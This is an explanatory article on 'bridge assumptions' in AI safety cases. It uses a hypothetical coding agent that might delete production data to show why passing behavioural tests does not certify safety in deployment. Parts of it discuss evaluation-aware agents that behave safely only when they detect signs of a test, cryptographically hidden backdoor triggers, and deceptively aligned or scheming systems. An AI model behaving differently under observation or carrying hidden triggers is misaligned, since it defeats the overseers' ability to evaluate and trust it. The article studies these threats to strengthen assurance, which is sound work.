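# Bridge assumptions in AI safety arguments

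## What is a bridge assumption?

A bridge assumption is a premise in an argument that an AI system is safe. It links a property that somebody has checked, such as good behaviour in tests, to a different property that the decision depends on, such as a low rate of harm in use. A company, auditor or regulator assumes that if the first property holds, the second does too, often without writing the assumption down.

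Suppose a company has built a coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs software with little supervision. Its engineers worry that the agent might delete production data, the live records customers depend on. They put it through 3,000 test sessions on copies of the company's systems, read the logs and find no such deletions. The company concludes that it will delete production data in fewer than 1 in 100,000 real sessions, and releases the agent.

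The engineers checked for property A, which is no deletion in 3,000 test sessions. The company wants property S, which is deletion in fewer than 1 in 100,000 real sessions. The logs establish that the agent has A, but they contain no real sessions. To conclude that the agent has S, the company must also assume that an agent with A has S, and this is called the bridge assumption.

Nobody measures S before the release. Measuring it would take several hundred thousand sessions with real customers' data at stake, and a company that already had such a record would have little need for the tests. The argument is therefore the same whether S is true or false. Even if a reviewer recounts the test sessions, rereads the logs and confirms that the conclusion follows from the premises, the agent may still wipe a customer's database after release.

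### Safety cases and their parts

Developers set out arguments of this kind in safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines a safety case as an organised argument in which a developer uses evidence to show that a system is safe enough for a particular use and setting. British nuclear regulation formally adopted the practice in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) traces its growth to disasters such as the Flixborough factory explosion of 1974 and the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988.

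A claim is a statement that can be true or false, and the top claim of the coding agent's safety case would be S. Subclaims are narrower claims that together should establish the claim above them, such as the claim that the engineers' log checker catches every deletion. Evidence is the material at the bottom of the argument, here the logs, the test scripts and a report by outside testers. A warrant is the stated reason a piece of evidence or a subclaim supports the claim above it. The term comes from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, whose analysis of arguments in the 1950s underlies the notations safety engineers now use.

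People often leave warrants out. *Using Warrants As a Window to Epistemic Framing* (2008), a paper on how physics students argue, describes the warrant as "the bridge, sometimes unspoken" between data and claim. Its example is someone who calls Jack Nicklaus the greatest golfer alive because he won the Masters six times. The speaker has not said why Masters titles measure greatness. Safety cases can also omit warrants. In Adelard's *Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE)*, a guide to one common notation, the element that explains the link is optional, and an author may omit it where the intended readers understand the approach well. Feakins and colleagues found that in *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), which covers the risk of cyberattack, the claim that the system poses no risk of a novel attack rests directly on evidence, with no argument in between.

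Every step in a safety case needs a warrant, and many warrants are harmless. A bridge assumption is what the warrant takes for granted when the step infers something about a property nobody examined from a different property that somebody did. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) draw nearly the same distinction in *Assurance 2.0 in a Nutshell* between a "measured claim", which states what the evidence is, and a "useful claim", which states what it means. In their example from ordinary software, the measured claim is that the tests exercised the program's branching conditions to a given standard and found no faults, and the useful claim is that the program contains no unreachable code.

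Hawkins distinguishes rebutting a claim, by giving evidence that it is false, from undercutting it, by attacking the connection between the claim and its support. A doubt about a bridge undercuts the claim. A logged deletion in a real session would count towards a rebuttal of S. But if all 3,000 test sessions turned out to have run with read-only access, the agent could not have deleted anything even if it had tried. That discovery would undercut S, because the company would no longer have a reason to think the agent is safe, even though it might be.

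A safety case can contain a false bridge assumption even if it has no careless errors. Carelessness is a separate and more familiar problem. The official review of the loss of a British Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006, which Hawkins quotes, called the aircraft's safety case "riddled with errors", but better engineers could have corrected those errors.

### The strict form and the probabilistic form

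In its strict form, a bridge assumption is the claim that every system that is still possible and has A also has S. "Still possible" means consistent with everything else the company knows about the system, such as how it trained the agent and which permissions the agent holds. A single possible exception makes the strict form false, and one is easy to describe for the coding agent. The agent could work flawlessly in all 3,000 sessions but delete old tables to clear space whenever a disk is nearly full. None of the test machines had a nearly full disk. If the disk is nearly full in 1 of every 10,000 real sessions, this agent has A but lacks S.

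Mansouri and Arai (2026), in *Deployment-complete benchmarking*, give the strict form a mathematical counterpart. Let E be the function that assigns to each candidate its test evidence, and D the function that assigns to each candidate the right decision about it. The evidence settles the decision exactly when D = φ(E) for some function φ, which means that no two candidates with the same evidence call for different decisions. If two such candidates do exist, further analysis of the same evidence cannot help, because any score computed from E alone is the same for both. The company therefore cannot distinguish the full-disk agent from a safe one by reanalysing its logs.

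Their data come from chemistry and materials science, not from AI agents, but show how common the problem can be. In Tox21, a public collection of toxicity tests, they took seven tests as the evidence and an eighth as the question that mattered. They grouped compounds that had identical results on the seven tests and reported that 97.9% of the groups were mixed, meaning that compounds within the group differed on the eighth.

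The full-disk agent may be contrived, and perhaps nobody trains agents like that. But the 3,000 sessions can't support this objection, because the full-disk agent would have produced the same logs. The support has to come from somewhere else, such as knowledge of the training process or experience with similar agents, and it belongs in the safety case. *the limits of black box evaluations two hypotheticals*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes the same point with examples that it admits are unrealistic. It argues that readers who feel sure the examples don't apply to current models should ask where that knowledge comes from.

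The probabilistic form is weaker. It requires only that P(S | A) ≥ 1 − d, meaning that a system with A also has S with probability at least 1 − d, where d is a small number that the company must specify. The probability may be a frequency, the share of safe agents among all those that this training process could produce and that would pass these tests. More often it will be a reviewer's degree of belief about this one agent, because nobody has many comparable agents whose records in use are known.

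The two forms match a distinction that safety engineers already draw. Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, call a step deductive if the subclaims guarantee the claim and inductive if they only strongly support it, and they want steps to be deductive wherever possible. For evidence they consider a rule like the probabilistic form, which accepts a claim once its probability given the evidence passes a threshold, and they find it insufficient by itself. Evidence should also discriminate between the claim and its negation. One measure that they describe takes the probability of the evidence e if the claim c is true and compares it with the probability of e if c is false:

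[P(e | c) − P(e | not c)] / [P(e | c) + P(e | not c)]

The measure runs from −1 to 1, and values near zero indicate weak evidence. If we assume for now that the coding agent's test sessions are just like real ones, an agent that deletes data in 1 session in 100,000, exactly the company's limit, has about a 97% chance of completing 3,000 test sessions without deleting any. An agent that deletes data ten times as often has about a 74% chance. The measure is therefore roughly 0.13, which is weak evidence. When the comparison is with the full-disk agent, which always passes, the measure is about zero, and the reviewer's belief in S should stay where it was before the tests.

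The number d is also easy to confuse with the rate in S. The rate is how often a safe agent may delete data, while d is the chance that the agent is not safe in that sense. If the company puts d at 5%, and an agent without S would delete data in 1 session in 100, the overall expected rate is at most 0.95 × 0.00001 + 0.05 × 0.01, or about 1 in 2,000 sessions. That is about fifty times the limit, and nearly all of it comes from doubt about the bridge assumption. A company that wants to claim very small rates therefore needs a very small d too, and it is hard to see how 3,000 clean sessions could justify one.

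### Margins of error, operating conditions and definitions

A margin of error expresses the uncertainty that comes from testing only a sample. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, distinguishes it from two other requirements on a safety test: that the test inputs represent those the system will receive in deployment, and that good results carry over beyond the examples tested. Only the margin of error shrinks as the sample grows. Kaur calculates that a tester needs 298 clean trials to have less than a 5% chance of wrongly certifying a system with a 1% harm rate. The same arithmetic gives about 3,000 trials for a rate of 1 in 1,000, and about 300,000 for 1 in 100,000.

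So the company has also made a statistical mistake. Even if its test sessions were a fair sample of real ones, they would support a claim a hundred times weaker than the one it makes. It could correct this by running 300,000 sessions, but if those ran on the same machines with the same empty disks, the full-disk agent would pass them all. Mansouri and Arai showed this kind of problem in a simulation, using intervals meant to contain the true value 95% of the time. The intervals did so 94.98% of the time for the quantity the benchmark measured, but only 10.07% of the time for the unmeasured quantity that deployment depended on.

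An operating condition, such as "only the company's own staff use the agent", limits what the safety case covers. The company can enforce the condition and watch for breaches, and if somebody breaks it, the safety case no longer applies. A bridge assumption can be false even when everyone keeps to every operating condition. Operating conditions can reduce how much a bridge assumption has to cover, since restricting the agent to staff who set tasks like those in the tests makes its actual use more like the tests. Writers also mix the two up. Buhl and colleagues list under "assumptions" both how people will use a system, which can be an operating condition, and how effective its safeguards are, which is a claim about the world that a developer cannot make true by writing it into the scope.

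Definitions fix what words mean. The company has to decide whether "deletion" includes data that it can restore from a backup, and this choice changes what S means without giving any reason to believe it. A definition can also hide a bridge assumption. If the company defines "safe" as "passed the 3,000 sessions", then an agent that passed them is safe by definition, but a manager who gives it access to customers' data because it is called "safe" still assumes that it will behave there as it did in the sessions.

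### The main bridges in AI safety

Four bridges carry much of the weight in current arguments about AI systems:

- From tests to deployment: a system that behaves well in tests will behave well in use.
- From inability on test tasks to inability to do harm: a model that fails a set of dangerous tasks could not cause the harm that those tasks stand for.
- From honesty to safety: a system that reports truthfully what it does and intends will not cause serious harm, or people will be able to stop it in time.
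- From a proof about a model to the real system: what mathematicians prove about a formal description also holds for the machine and its surroundings.

The second bridge is clear in an example safety case that Buhl and colleagues sketch, without claiming that it would be sound. Its objective is to keep the probability of an event that kills 1,000 people or more below 1 in 10 million per year. Its central evidence is that the system stays below certain capability thresholds. Buhl and colleagues add that a developer must also explain why staying below those thresholds implies that the risk is acceptable.

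The fourth can fail even though it starts from mathematics. *When Certificates Fail* (Bindra, 2026) reports a counterexample from software that interprets brain signals. When an attacker altered the input signals within a fixed limit, the classifier's accuracy fell by 25.7%, while a formal certificate of its robustness remained valid for all nine people tested. The certificate was correct about the property it covered, but that property did not ensure that the classifier would keep reading users' signals correctly, which is what they needed.

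### Where the phrase comes from

The phrase comes from *Behavior-Only Deployment Certification Requires Bridge Assumptions*, a paper by Shuo L. Liu at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. Liu uses it for anything that links the situations in an evaluation to those in deployment, and argues that behavioural tests cannot certify a claim about deployment without such a link. Liu names three kinds. The first is a wider range of situations that the tests can reach, which for the coding agent would mean adding full disks. The second is a structural restriction on what the system could be, such as a design in which the agent cannot delete tables. The third is trusted evidence that does not come from behaviour, such as an inspection of the model's inner workings.

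"Bridge assumption" is a slightly loose name, because it covers both things a developer does and things a developer assumes. Arguments from honesty or from a mathematical proof need such a premise just as much as arguments from behavioural tests do, and the term suits them equally well.

"Bridge assumption" is not yet a standard term. Safety engineers speak of warrants, side claims or just assumptions. Before Liu, *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (Murugesan and colleagues, 2024) described the arguments in a safety case as "bridging rules" that connect evidence to claims. "Bridge hypotheses" are a separate concept from the theory of embedded agents, which studies agents that are part of the world they reason about. These hypotheses connect an agent's perceptions to its model of the physical world.

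## Why can every check pass while the safety claim is false?

Two agents can behave identically in all the tests and differently in use, so every check can pass while the safety claim is false. The full-disk agent is an informal example. Liu's general construction shows the conditions that produce such a pair.

### Two policies with the same transcripts

A policy is the rule a system uses to choose what to do given its history, which is the record of everything that has happened so far. For the coding agent, a history includes the user's request, the files the agent has opened, and the commands it has run with their output.

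Liu starts with a fixed evaluator, Q. For the coding agent, Q is the whole testing procedure: the 3,000 tasks, the test machines and how those machines respond to each command. The histories the agent can reach under Q form the support of the test. Histories with a nearly full disk are outside the support.

The company wants to know whether R(π) ≤ r, where π is the agent's policy, R(π) is its risk in deployment and r is the limit, here 1 deletion in 100,000 sessions. Liu supposes that deployment contains a set B of bad histories outside the support. Take a policy π₀ that never deletes production data, and build a second policy π₁ from it:

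- On every history that Q can reach, π₁ does exactly what π₀ does.
- On histories in B, π₁ deletes production data.

The construction also works only if the company has no independent reason to rule out π₁. In Liu's terms, the class of admissible policies must allow behaviour to vary outside the support.

To see why no analysis of the transcripts can separate the two policies, consider how a test session unfolds. At each step the test environment produces an observation o and the agent responds with an action a. The probability of a whole transcript is a product over the steps:

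P(transcript) = product over steps i of P(oᵢ | history so far) × π(aᵢ | history so far, oᵢ)

The first factor depends only on the evaluator, so it is the same for both agents. The second depends on the policy, but it is also the same for both because π₁ matches π₀ on every history that can occur in a test. Both agents therefore take the first action with the same probabilities and reach the same second histories with the same probabilities, and so on to the end of the session. Each possible transcript has the same probability under π₀ as under π₁.

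Suppose the company uses a procedure that takes all the transcripts and either certifies the agent or refuses it. The procedure could be a statistical test, a panel of experts or another AI system. If it certifies π₀ 95% of the time, it also certifies π₁ 95% of the time, and making it stricter lowers both rates equally. Estimating the deletion rate doesn't distinguish the agents either. If π₁ meets a full disk in 1 of every 10,000 real sessions, the two agents' true rates differ by 1 in 10,000, but the company's estimates for them follow the same distribution. For at least one of the agents, the estimate must therefore be wrong by at least 1 in 20,000 on average. That error is five times the company's limit, and it doesn't shrink however many sessions the company runs.

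### When tests reach the bad situations rarely

Suppose a few test machines do fill up, so that each test session reaches B with probability e. Liu states that behavioural tests then need on the order of 1/e sessions to detect the bad policy with any fixed probability.

The transcripts of π₀ and π₁ can differ only if some session reaches B. The chance that at least one of m sessions does is at most m × e. So whatever the company does with the transcripts, its chance of refusing π₁ can exceed its chance of refusing π₀ by at most m × e. For that difference to be at least one half, the company needs at least 1/(2e) sessions.

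Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, works out similar results with explicit constants. If each session reaches B independently with probability e, the first visit comes after 1/e sessions on average, and the chance of at least one visit in m sessions is 1 − (1 − e)^m. For the coding agent this gives:

| Chance that a test session reaches B | Chance of at least one visit in 3,000 sessions | Sessions needed for a 95% chance of a visit |
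|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 95% | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 26% | about 30,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 3% | about 300,000 |
| 0 | 0% | no number is enough |

A visit to B reveals the problem only if the agent misbehaves on that visit. If the agent deletes data on one visit in ten, the company needs about ten times as many sessions to see a deletion as it would if the agent deleted data on every visit.

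Kaur's sample sizes come from the same arithmetic, but they bound the deletion rate only for sessions drawn in the same way as the test sessions. They provide little evidence about the rate in actual use if B is much more common there than in the tests. Srivastava gives the example of a self-driving car whose test data contain very little snow. Even if the manufacturer calculated the failure rate on those data correctly, the car may be unsafe for a buyer who drives in snow on nearly every trip.

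Srivastava also bounds the error that results. Let δ be the probability of reaching B in deployment and L the extra loss when that happens. For any method of estimating deployment risk from m test sessions, there is a model, safe or unsafe, for which the average error is at least

(δL / 4) × (1 − e)^m

Suppose one customer keeps its servers so full that the agent reaches B in 1 session in 10, compared with 1 in 10,000 in testing, and that every visit to B ends in a deletion. After 3,000 test sessions, the bound is about 1.9 percentage points, and the company's limit is 0.001 percentage points.

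Liu's evaluator is fixed in advance, but a good tester in practice will follow up on something odd in a log. Srivastava therefore considers testers who choose each input based on earlier answers, and constructs a model for which this doesn't help. The inputs that trigger bad behaviour are scattered without any pattern, so each input has the same probability e of being a trigger however the tester chose it, and the model's answers to other inputs give no hint of where the triggers are. After m attempts, the tester has found a trigger with probability at most m × e, just as with random sampling.

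This result applies to triggers without a pattern, but full disks have one. A tester who saw the agent check the free space before every command would know where to look next. The bound for adaptive testers is also weaker, because a patternless trigger is on average as rare in use as it is in tests. Srivastava uses cryptography to construct a trigger that is rare in tests and common in use, and that an adaptive tester still can't find. The model misbehaves only when its input contains two numbers that match under a secret function. The deployment environment holds a key that produces matching pairs, while a tester without the key could not find one with any feasible amount of computation. The result fails if the tester can compute the function, and it describes a password hidden by a saboteur better than a flaw that arises by accident in training.

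### Agents that can recognise a test

B is a narrow set of situations for the full-disk agent, but it can be much wider for an agent that responds to signs of a test, such as invented customer names or a standard opening instruction. B might then include every session without those signs, which would be most real use.

*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) calls an agent evaluation-aware if its policy depends on a signal Z that carries information about the test. The agent need not understand what a test is. It may have learned an accidental regularity in the test tasks, as an image classifier can learn to recognise cows by the grass around them. The definition also covers an agent that uses the signal to pursue different objectives in different settings.

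Santos-Grueiro's theorem has three assumptions:

- Finite testing: the evaluator observes behaviour on a finite set of histories only.
- Conditional behaviour: the possible policies include some that depend on Z.
- Hidden divergence: two of the possible policies agree on all the histories in the test and differ on others.

Those two policies are therefore indistinguishable under the test, so no analysis of behaviour in that test can establish which one the system has. The proof multiplies the same step-by-step probabilities as before and averages them over Z.

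The proof does not need the assumption about conditional behaviour. It depends almost entirely on the hidden-divergence assumption, which states that a pair like π₀ and π₁ exists. So the theorem gives no independent reason to think that such pairs are common, and Santos-Grueiro presents it as a conditional result, not a universal impossibility. Evaluation awareness explains how a pair could arise and why more tests of the same kind might not separate it. For example, if the company writes 10,000 new tasks in the style of the old ones, the new tasks will have the same invented customer names.

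Santos-Grueiro illustrates this with simulated agents that must cross a bridge over lava. The bridge always has guardrails in the test layouts, but only half the time in deployment. One agent avoids the lava with or without guardrails. The other follows the safe path when it detects guardrails and otherwise takes a risky shortcut. Over 100,000 test episodes each, the careful agent failed 0.009% of the time and the shortcut agent 0.008%. In deployment, the careful agent failed 0.024% of the time and the shortcut agent 48.4%. Because Santos-Grueiro specified both policies by hand, the simulation shows how large the gap between test and deployment failure rates can be, but doesn't measure how often training would produce one.

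There is also a more hopeful result in the same work. Let I be the mutual information between Z and the setting, which measures how much the signal reveals about whether the agent is in a test. If tests and real sessions are equally common, I is 0 when the signal reveals nothing and about 0.69 when it always gives the answer away. Let V be the largest difference between the probability of any kind of behaviour in tests and its probability in deployment. Then

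V ≤ √(2I)

provided that the setting affects the agent only through Z. Making tests harder to recognise therefore limits how far behaviour can diverge. Unfortunately, the square root makes the guarantee weak for rare events. A small leak of I = 0.01 still allows a difference of 14 percentage points. To guarantee that the coding agent's deletion rate differs by no more than 1 in 100,000, the company would need I to be at most about 1 in 20 billion, and it is hard to see how anyone could measure a leak that small.

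### Checking whether the evidence settles the decision

These constructions show that a company's tests may not settle the decision. Mansouri and Arai try to determine directly whether a particular set of tests does. Their condition is that the right decision must be a function of the evidence. This can be checked in practice, because a single mixed group, in which cases share the same evidence but call for different decisions, is enough to show that the evidence is incomplete. The policies π₀ and π₁ would form such a group.

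Adding a new kind of evidence can split mixed groups. Mansouri and Arai tried this on the toxicity data, where seven tests serve as evidence about an eighth. A rule that used only the seven tests was wrong on 1.19% of compounds. They then used the seven tests only for compounds whose group had a clear enough answer, and looked up the eighth test's result for the rest. The error rate fell to 0.027%. But the seven tests decided only 0.66% of the compounds, so the improvement came almost entirely from looking up the answer. For the coding agent, the equivalent of the eighth test is several hundred thousand sessions with real customers, which is the measurement the company wanted to avoid.

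An assumption can sometimes replace the missing measurement. In one of Mansouri and Arai's simulations, the evidence alone settled the decision for 16.1% of candidates. When they added a known mathematical relation between the quantity the benchmark measured and a hidden quantity it didn't, the share rose to 97.0%, with no false decisions. The relation was valid because they had built it into the simulation. A company could make a similar gain by assuming that its agent treats production data the same way at every level of disk space, but it would need its own reasons to believe that.

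The check is also harder to do on AI agents than on chemicals. Mansouri and Arai could count mixed groups because they had the result of the eighth test for many compounds. The company has one agent, or perhaps a few versions of it, and doesn't know the right decision about any of them. It can show that its evidence is incomplete by describing a pair such as π₀ and π₁, but it can't tell how often such pairs occur.

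### The range of risk that tests leave open

Evidence that doesn't settle a decision may still narrow the possible risks. *AGENT-RISK* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studies changes to agents already in use. It defines the identified set as the values of the risk that remain possible given the records. If the set contains one value, the records determine the risk. Otherwise the company can claim only that the risk lies somewhere in the set.

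Their method applies to signs of testing, which they call oversight cues. Suppose the agent's behaviour depends only on the cue c that it sees and on chance. Let P(c) be how often the cue appears in deployment and f(c) how often the agent fails when it appears. The deployment risk is then

sum over cues seen in testing of P(c) × f(c) + sum over cues never seen in testing of P(c) × f(c)

Tests can estimate f(c) for the cues that appeared in them, but for any other cue, f(c) could be anything from 0 to 1. The risk in deployment could therefore lie anywhere in an interval whose width is the probability of meeting an untested cue there.

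If 2% of the coding agent's real sessions contain a cue absent from all the tests, and the agent never fails on the cues that were tested, its risk is between 0 and 2%. The upper bound is 2,000 times the company's limit of 1 in 100,000. To lower the bound to that limit, the company would need tests that cover the cues in all but 1 in 100,000 real sessions. It would also need to know how common each cue is in real use and be sure it had recorded every cue that matters.

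One of Zhao and colleagues' experiments produced an interval of this kind and then narrowed it. They had records of 7,200 episodes in which an agent worked in an isolated test environment while a monitor scored each command for risk. They wanted to know how often the agent would do harm if a gate refused the riskiest commands and let it try again. Because the monitor never blocked a command, the records contained no information on what the agent would do after a refusal. The records were consistent with a harm rate between 24.4% and 34.5% for one proposed gate, and between 10.0% and 45.1% for another. The ceiling of 25% fell inside both intervals, so the records were not enough to determine whether either gate would meet it.

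Zhao and colleagues then used saved copies of the environment to restart the episodes that each gate would have interrupted, and let the agent continue after the refusal. This gave estimates of 27.9% and 15.8%. Live trials gave 28.8% and 16.5%, so the first gate was over the ceiling and the second was under it. Another 7,200 episodes without refusals would have made the ends of the intervals more precise, but the intervals would have stayed about as wide.

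They also tested what happens when a cue is missing from the records. When they told the agent about the gate in its instructions, it aborted more episodes than they had predicted from the records of agents that hadn't been told. The agents in these experiments weren't trying to evade oversight, so a new cue can change behaviour without any scheming.

### A ceiling on confidence

Bridge assumptions also limit how much a company gains by checking its evidence more carefully. In terms of the checked property A and the wanted property S, the probability that the agent is safe is

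P(S) = P(S | A) × P(A) + P(S | not A) × P(not A)

The company may be slightly unsure of A, perhaps because its log checker misses some deletions. Suppose that P(A) is 0.99 and P(S | A) is 0.8. The probability that A and S are both true is then 0.792, and the cases where A is false can add at most 0.01, so P(S) is between 0.792 and 0.802. If an audit of the logs raises P(A) to 0.999, P(S) is between 0.799 and 0.801. The audit removes nine tenths of the doubt about A, but P(S) stays near 0.8, and even a perfect audit would leave it at 0.8. Raising P(S | A) from 0.8 to 0.9 would increase P(S) by almost ten percentage points.

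The company could run more tests instead of auditing old ones, and this would help up to a point. P(S | A) should be higher when A is no deletion in 300,000 sessions than when A is no deletion in 3,000. Suppose that before any tests a reviewer gives the agent a 60% chance of being safe, a 25% chance of failing in situations that the tests can reach, and a 15% chance of failing only in situations that they can't. Enough clean sessions will nearly eliminate the 25%, which raises the probability that the agent is safe from 0.6 to 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.15) = 0.8. Further clean sessions won't raise it any more, because a safe agent and an agent with a hidden failure are equally likely to produce them.

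### How probable are the bad policies?

An obvious objection is that 15% is far too high. Liu, Santos-Grueiro and Srivastava all prove worst-case results over wide classes of policies. They show that a policy such as π₁ is possible, but not that training would produce it. Similarly, one can always draw a curve that passes through every measured point and swings widely in between, but engineers are right not to worry about most such curves.

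Trained agents are plausibly similar. An agent uses the same learned parameters in every situation, so whatever makes it careful with databases on a test machine probably also operates on a machine with less disk space. An agent that is careful everywhere except on B would have to have learned an exception, and ordinary training may do nothing to produce one. Some arguments for honest AI systems rely on a similar claim, that dangerous predictors are rare among those that fit the data.

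The toxicity data give this reply some support. Nearly all the groups were mixed, but the rule that classified every compound from the seven tests was rarely wrong. So a strict bridge assumption can fail almost everywhere while decisions based on it are usually correct. However, Mansouri and Arai also calculated that the seven tests removed only about 15% of the errors made by giving every compound the most common answer. The error rate was low mostly because one answer was much more common than the other. Researchers knew this because they had eighth-test results for many compounds. Nobody has comparable data on deployed agents that passed a given set of tests.

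The critics of behavioural testing accept much of the reply. Liu considers behavioural tests useful for finding bugs and for estimating risk under the conditions tested. Santos-Grueiro calls them indispensable for assessing what systems can do, and denies that good behaviour in tests implies deception. But Santos-Grueiro doesn't trust training to exclude the bad policies, and cites an experiment in which about 1,500 examples and a standard training method were enough to make a small language model change its behaviour in response to an explicit sign of testing. The experiment shows that such policies are easy to produce on purpose, but it is much weaker evidence that they arise by accident.

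The reply may well be correct for the coding agent, but it is a claim about which policies training produces, and the test logs are not enough to establish that. "An agent trained like this, which passes these tests, will rarely fail elsewhere" is itself a bridge assumption in the probabilistic form, with "rarely" in place of a number.

The highest probability of a hidden failure that the company can accept depends on how often that failure would delete data. Suppose that the agent is either perfectly safe or has one hidden failure, and that the company will accept an expected rate of 1 deletion in 100,000 sessions. If the hidden failure is the full-disk one, which causes a deletion in 1 of every 10,000 sessions, its probability can be as high as 10%. If the agent instead recognises tests and deletes data in 1 of every 100 ordinary sessions, the probability must be no more than 1 in 1,000.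 General experience of how training works might justify the first figure. The second is much harder to justify, especially if the company kept retraining the agent until it passed, because such retraining rewards an agent that is careful only during tests as much as one that is always careful.

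## How is a bridge assumption stated in a safety case?

Safety engineers can write a bridge assumption as a numbered statement, with reasons for believing it and a list of doubts about it. They can also leave it out, and the safety case will look just as tidy. The company with the coding agent might have written only this:

- Claim: the agent deletes production data in fewer than 1 in 100,000 real sessions.
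- Evidence: the agent deleted no production data in 3,000 test sessions.

If a safety case doesn't state its assumption that real sessions resemble test sessions, a reviewer who doubts the assumption has no statement to object to. The two common notations, Goal Structuring Notation and Claims-Argument-Evidence, both have a place for this statement, but authors may leave it empty. Assurance 2.0, a stricter method, requires them to fill it.

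### Goal Structuring Notation

Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) is a way of drawing a safety argument as a diagram. Researchers at the University of York developed it in the early 1990s because they found Toulmin's scheme awkward for safety arguments. GSN users agreed on a standard in 2011. Feakins and colleagues cite evidence from 2014 that three quarters of British military aircraft had safety cases in GSN.

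In GSN, a claim is called a goal. A solution is a reference to evidence, such as a test report, and a strategy explains how several smaller goals together establish a larger one. Authors can attach assumptions and justifications to any goal or strategy. The company could attach the assumption "real sessions resemble test sessions" to its top goal. An assumption in GSN is taken as true, so to argue for the statement, the company would have to make it a goal with its own evidence. The company could also use an assurance claim point, a mark showing that a separate statement of confidence accompanies the marked part of the diagram.

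Feakins and colleagues drew such a diagram for an advanced AI system. Its top goal is that the system does not lead to catastrophic impact. Two hazardous events appear below that goal. In the first, the system helps somebody make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In the second, the system is deceptively aligned, meaning it behaves well in training while pursuing other aims. The argument about each event covers measures taken during development, at deployment and afterwards. These hazards are two examples chosen from many, so a developer who used the diagram as a safety case would also have to assume that no other hazard leads to catastrophe. The developer should attach that assumption to the top goal, where a reviewer can challenge it.

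The Nimrod review criticised how engineers used GSN. Starting a diagram from the goal "the aircraft is acceptably safe" can encourage engineers to collect support for a conclusion they already hold. The review also criticised consultants for producing charts several yards long. Two years earlier, Ibrahim Habli (one of Feakins's co-authors) and Tim Kelly (who did much to develop the notation) had warned against mistaking a GSN diagram for the safety case it depicts.

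### Claims-Argument-Evidence and substitution

Claims-Argument-Evidence (CAE) has only the three elements in its name. In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) describe the argument as the rule that provides "the bridge" between a claim and what its author already knows or assumes. They define a claim as a statement about a property of a particular object. This definition makes bridge assumptions easier to find, because a reader can check whether the object or the property has changed between two claims.

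An author uses a substitution when they replace a claim about one object or property with a claim about another. A side claim explains why the replacement is acceptable. For example, a car maker might replace the claim that its production cars stop within 40 metres with the claim that a prototype does. The side claim would be that the production cars have the same brakes, tyres and weight as the prototype.

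The coding agent's argument has three steps in CAE:

- From the logs to the claim that the agent deleted nothing in 3,000 test sessions. This relies on the log checker.
- From that claim to a deletion rate of at most 1 in 1,000 in sessions like the tests, with 95% confidence. This is a calculation.
- From the rate in sessions like the tests to the rate in real sessions. This is a substitution, and its side claim is the bridge assumption.

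Writing the steps separately also shows that the company's statistical mistake belongs to the second step and not to the substitution.

Lee and colleagues describe another substitution that arises with AI systems. Many companies build their products on another firm's model, and if that firm updates the model without telling them, the agents in use are no longer the ones they tested. Aircraft makers can freeze a design after certification, but a company that rents its model may be unable to.

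Comparisons often contain substitutions too. According to Lee and colleagues, developers often judge an AI system against the people or software it replaces, although nobody formally certified those as safe. The company might show that its agent deletes data no more often than its human engineers do. To conclude that the agent is safe, the company would have to assume that the engineers' rate is acceptable, and perhaps nobody has checked whether it is.

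### Warrants and defeaters in Assurance 2.0

Assurance 2.0, which Bloomfield and Rushby developed from CAE, requires authors to write a warrant explaining the link at every step. They must also keep a record of defeaters, which are specific doubts that would invalidate a claim or an inference if they were true. For each defeater, they record whether they refuted it with evidence, changed the system or the claim so that it no longer applies, or accepted it as a remaining doubt. The aim is what Bloomfield and Rushby call indefeasible confidence, meaning that no remaining doubt would change the decision even if it proved correct.

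In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) tried the method on a situation much like the coding agent's. They invented a company called RobotCorp, which makes robots that work alongside people and wants an AI agent to write the robots' software. They examined the danger that the agent schemes, or secretly pursues its own aims. They started from a safety case published by Google DeepMind and a review of it, and they withdrew a warrant about oversight that they had inherited. They also raised three doubts about RobotCorp's ability to stop a misbehaving agent in time. The company might take too long to respond to a detected problem, the agent's abilities might grow during the period that the claim covers, and robots already sold would still contain the agent's code.

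Barrett and colleagues concluded that the method was useful because it led them to change the system and the argument as they went along. That is a reasonable conclusion from a role-play, but we can't tell from the trial whether engineers under pressure to release a real product would find the important defeaters.

The term "felicitous falsehood", from the philosopher Catherine Elgin, describes a simplification that is strictly false but true enough for the decision. The assumption "real sessions are like test sessions" could be one. A difference that causes a deletion in 1 of every 10,000 real sessions hardly matters if the company claims a deletion rate of 1 in 100, but it makes a claim of 1 in 100,000 false.

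A record of defeaters contains only the doubts that somebody thought of, so answering all of them doesn't show that none are missing. The company's engineers would list a full disk only if it occurred to them that disks fill up. Some premises seem too obvious to list but can still be false, such as the premise that a test environment is sealed off from the outside world. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into real organisations' systems during tests in misconfigured environments.

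### Numerical forms

"The test sessions are representative" is too vague to be a good warrant, because almost no finding would contradict it. A numerical warrant specifies how much real use may differ from the tests, so a reviewer can calculate how that difference would affect the risk.

Let T(x) be the frequency of situation x in the tests and U(x) its frequency in use. Let f(x) be the expected loss when the agent is in that situation, on a scale from 0 to 1. For the coding agent, the loss is 1 if it deletes production data and 0 otherwise, so f(x) is the probability of a deletion. Then

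tested risk = sum over x of T(x) × f(x)

deployment risk = sum over x of U(x) × f(x)

From its 3,000 clean sessions, the company can conclude with 95% confidence that the tested risk is at most 0.001. The table gives the resulting limit on deployment risk under each of three possible warrants.

| Warrant | Limit on deployment risk | Limit if tested risk is at most 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions are identical: U(x) = T(x) for every x | tested risk | 0.001 |
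| No situation is more than k times as frequent in use as in tests: U(x) ≤ k × T(x) for every x | k × tested risk | 0.01 if k = 10 |
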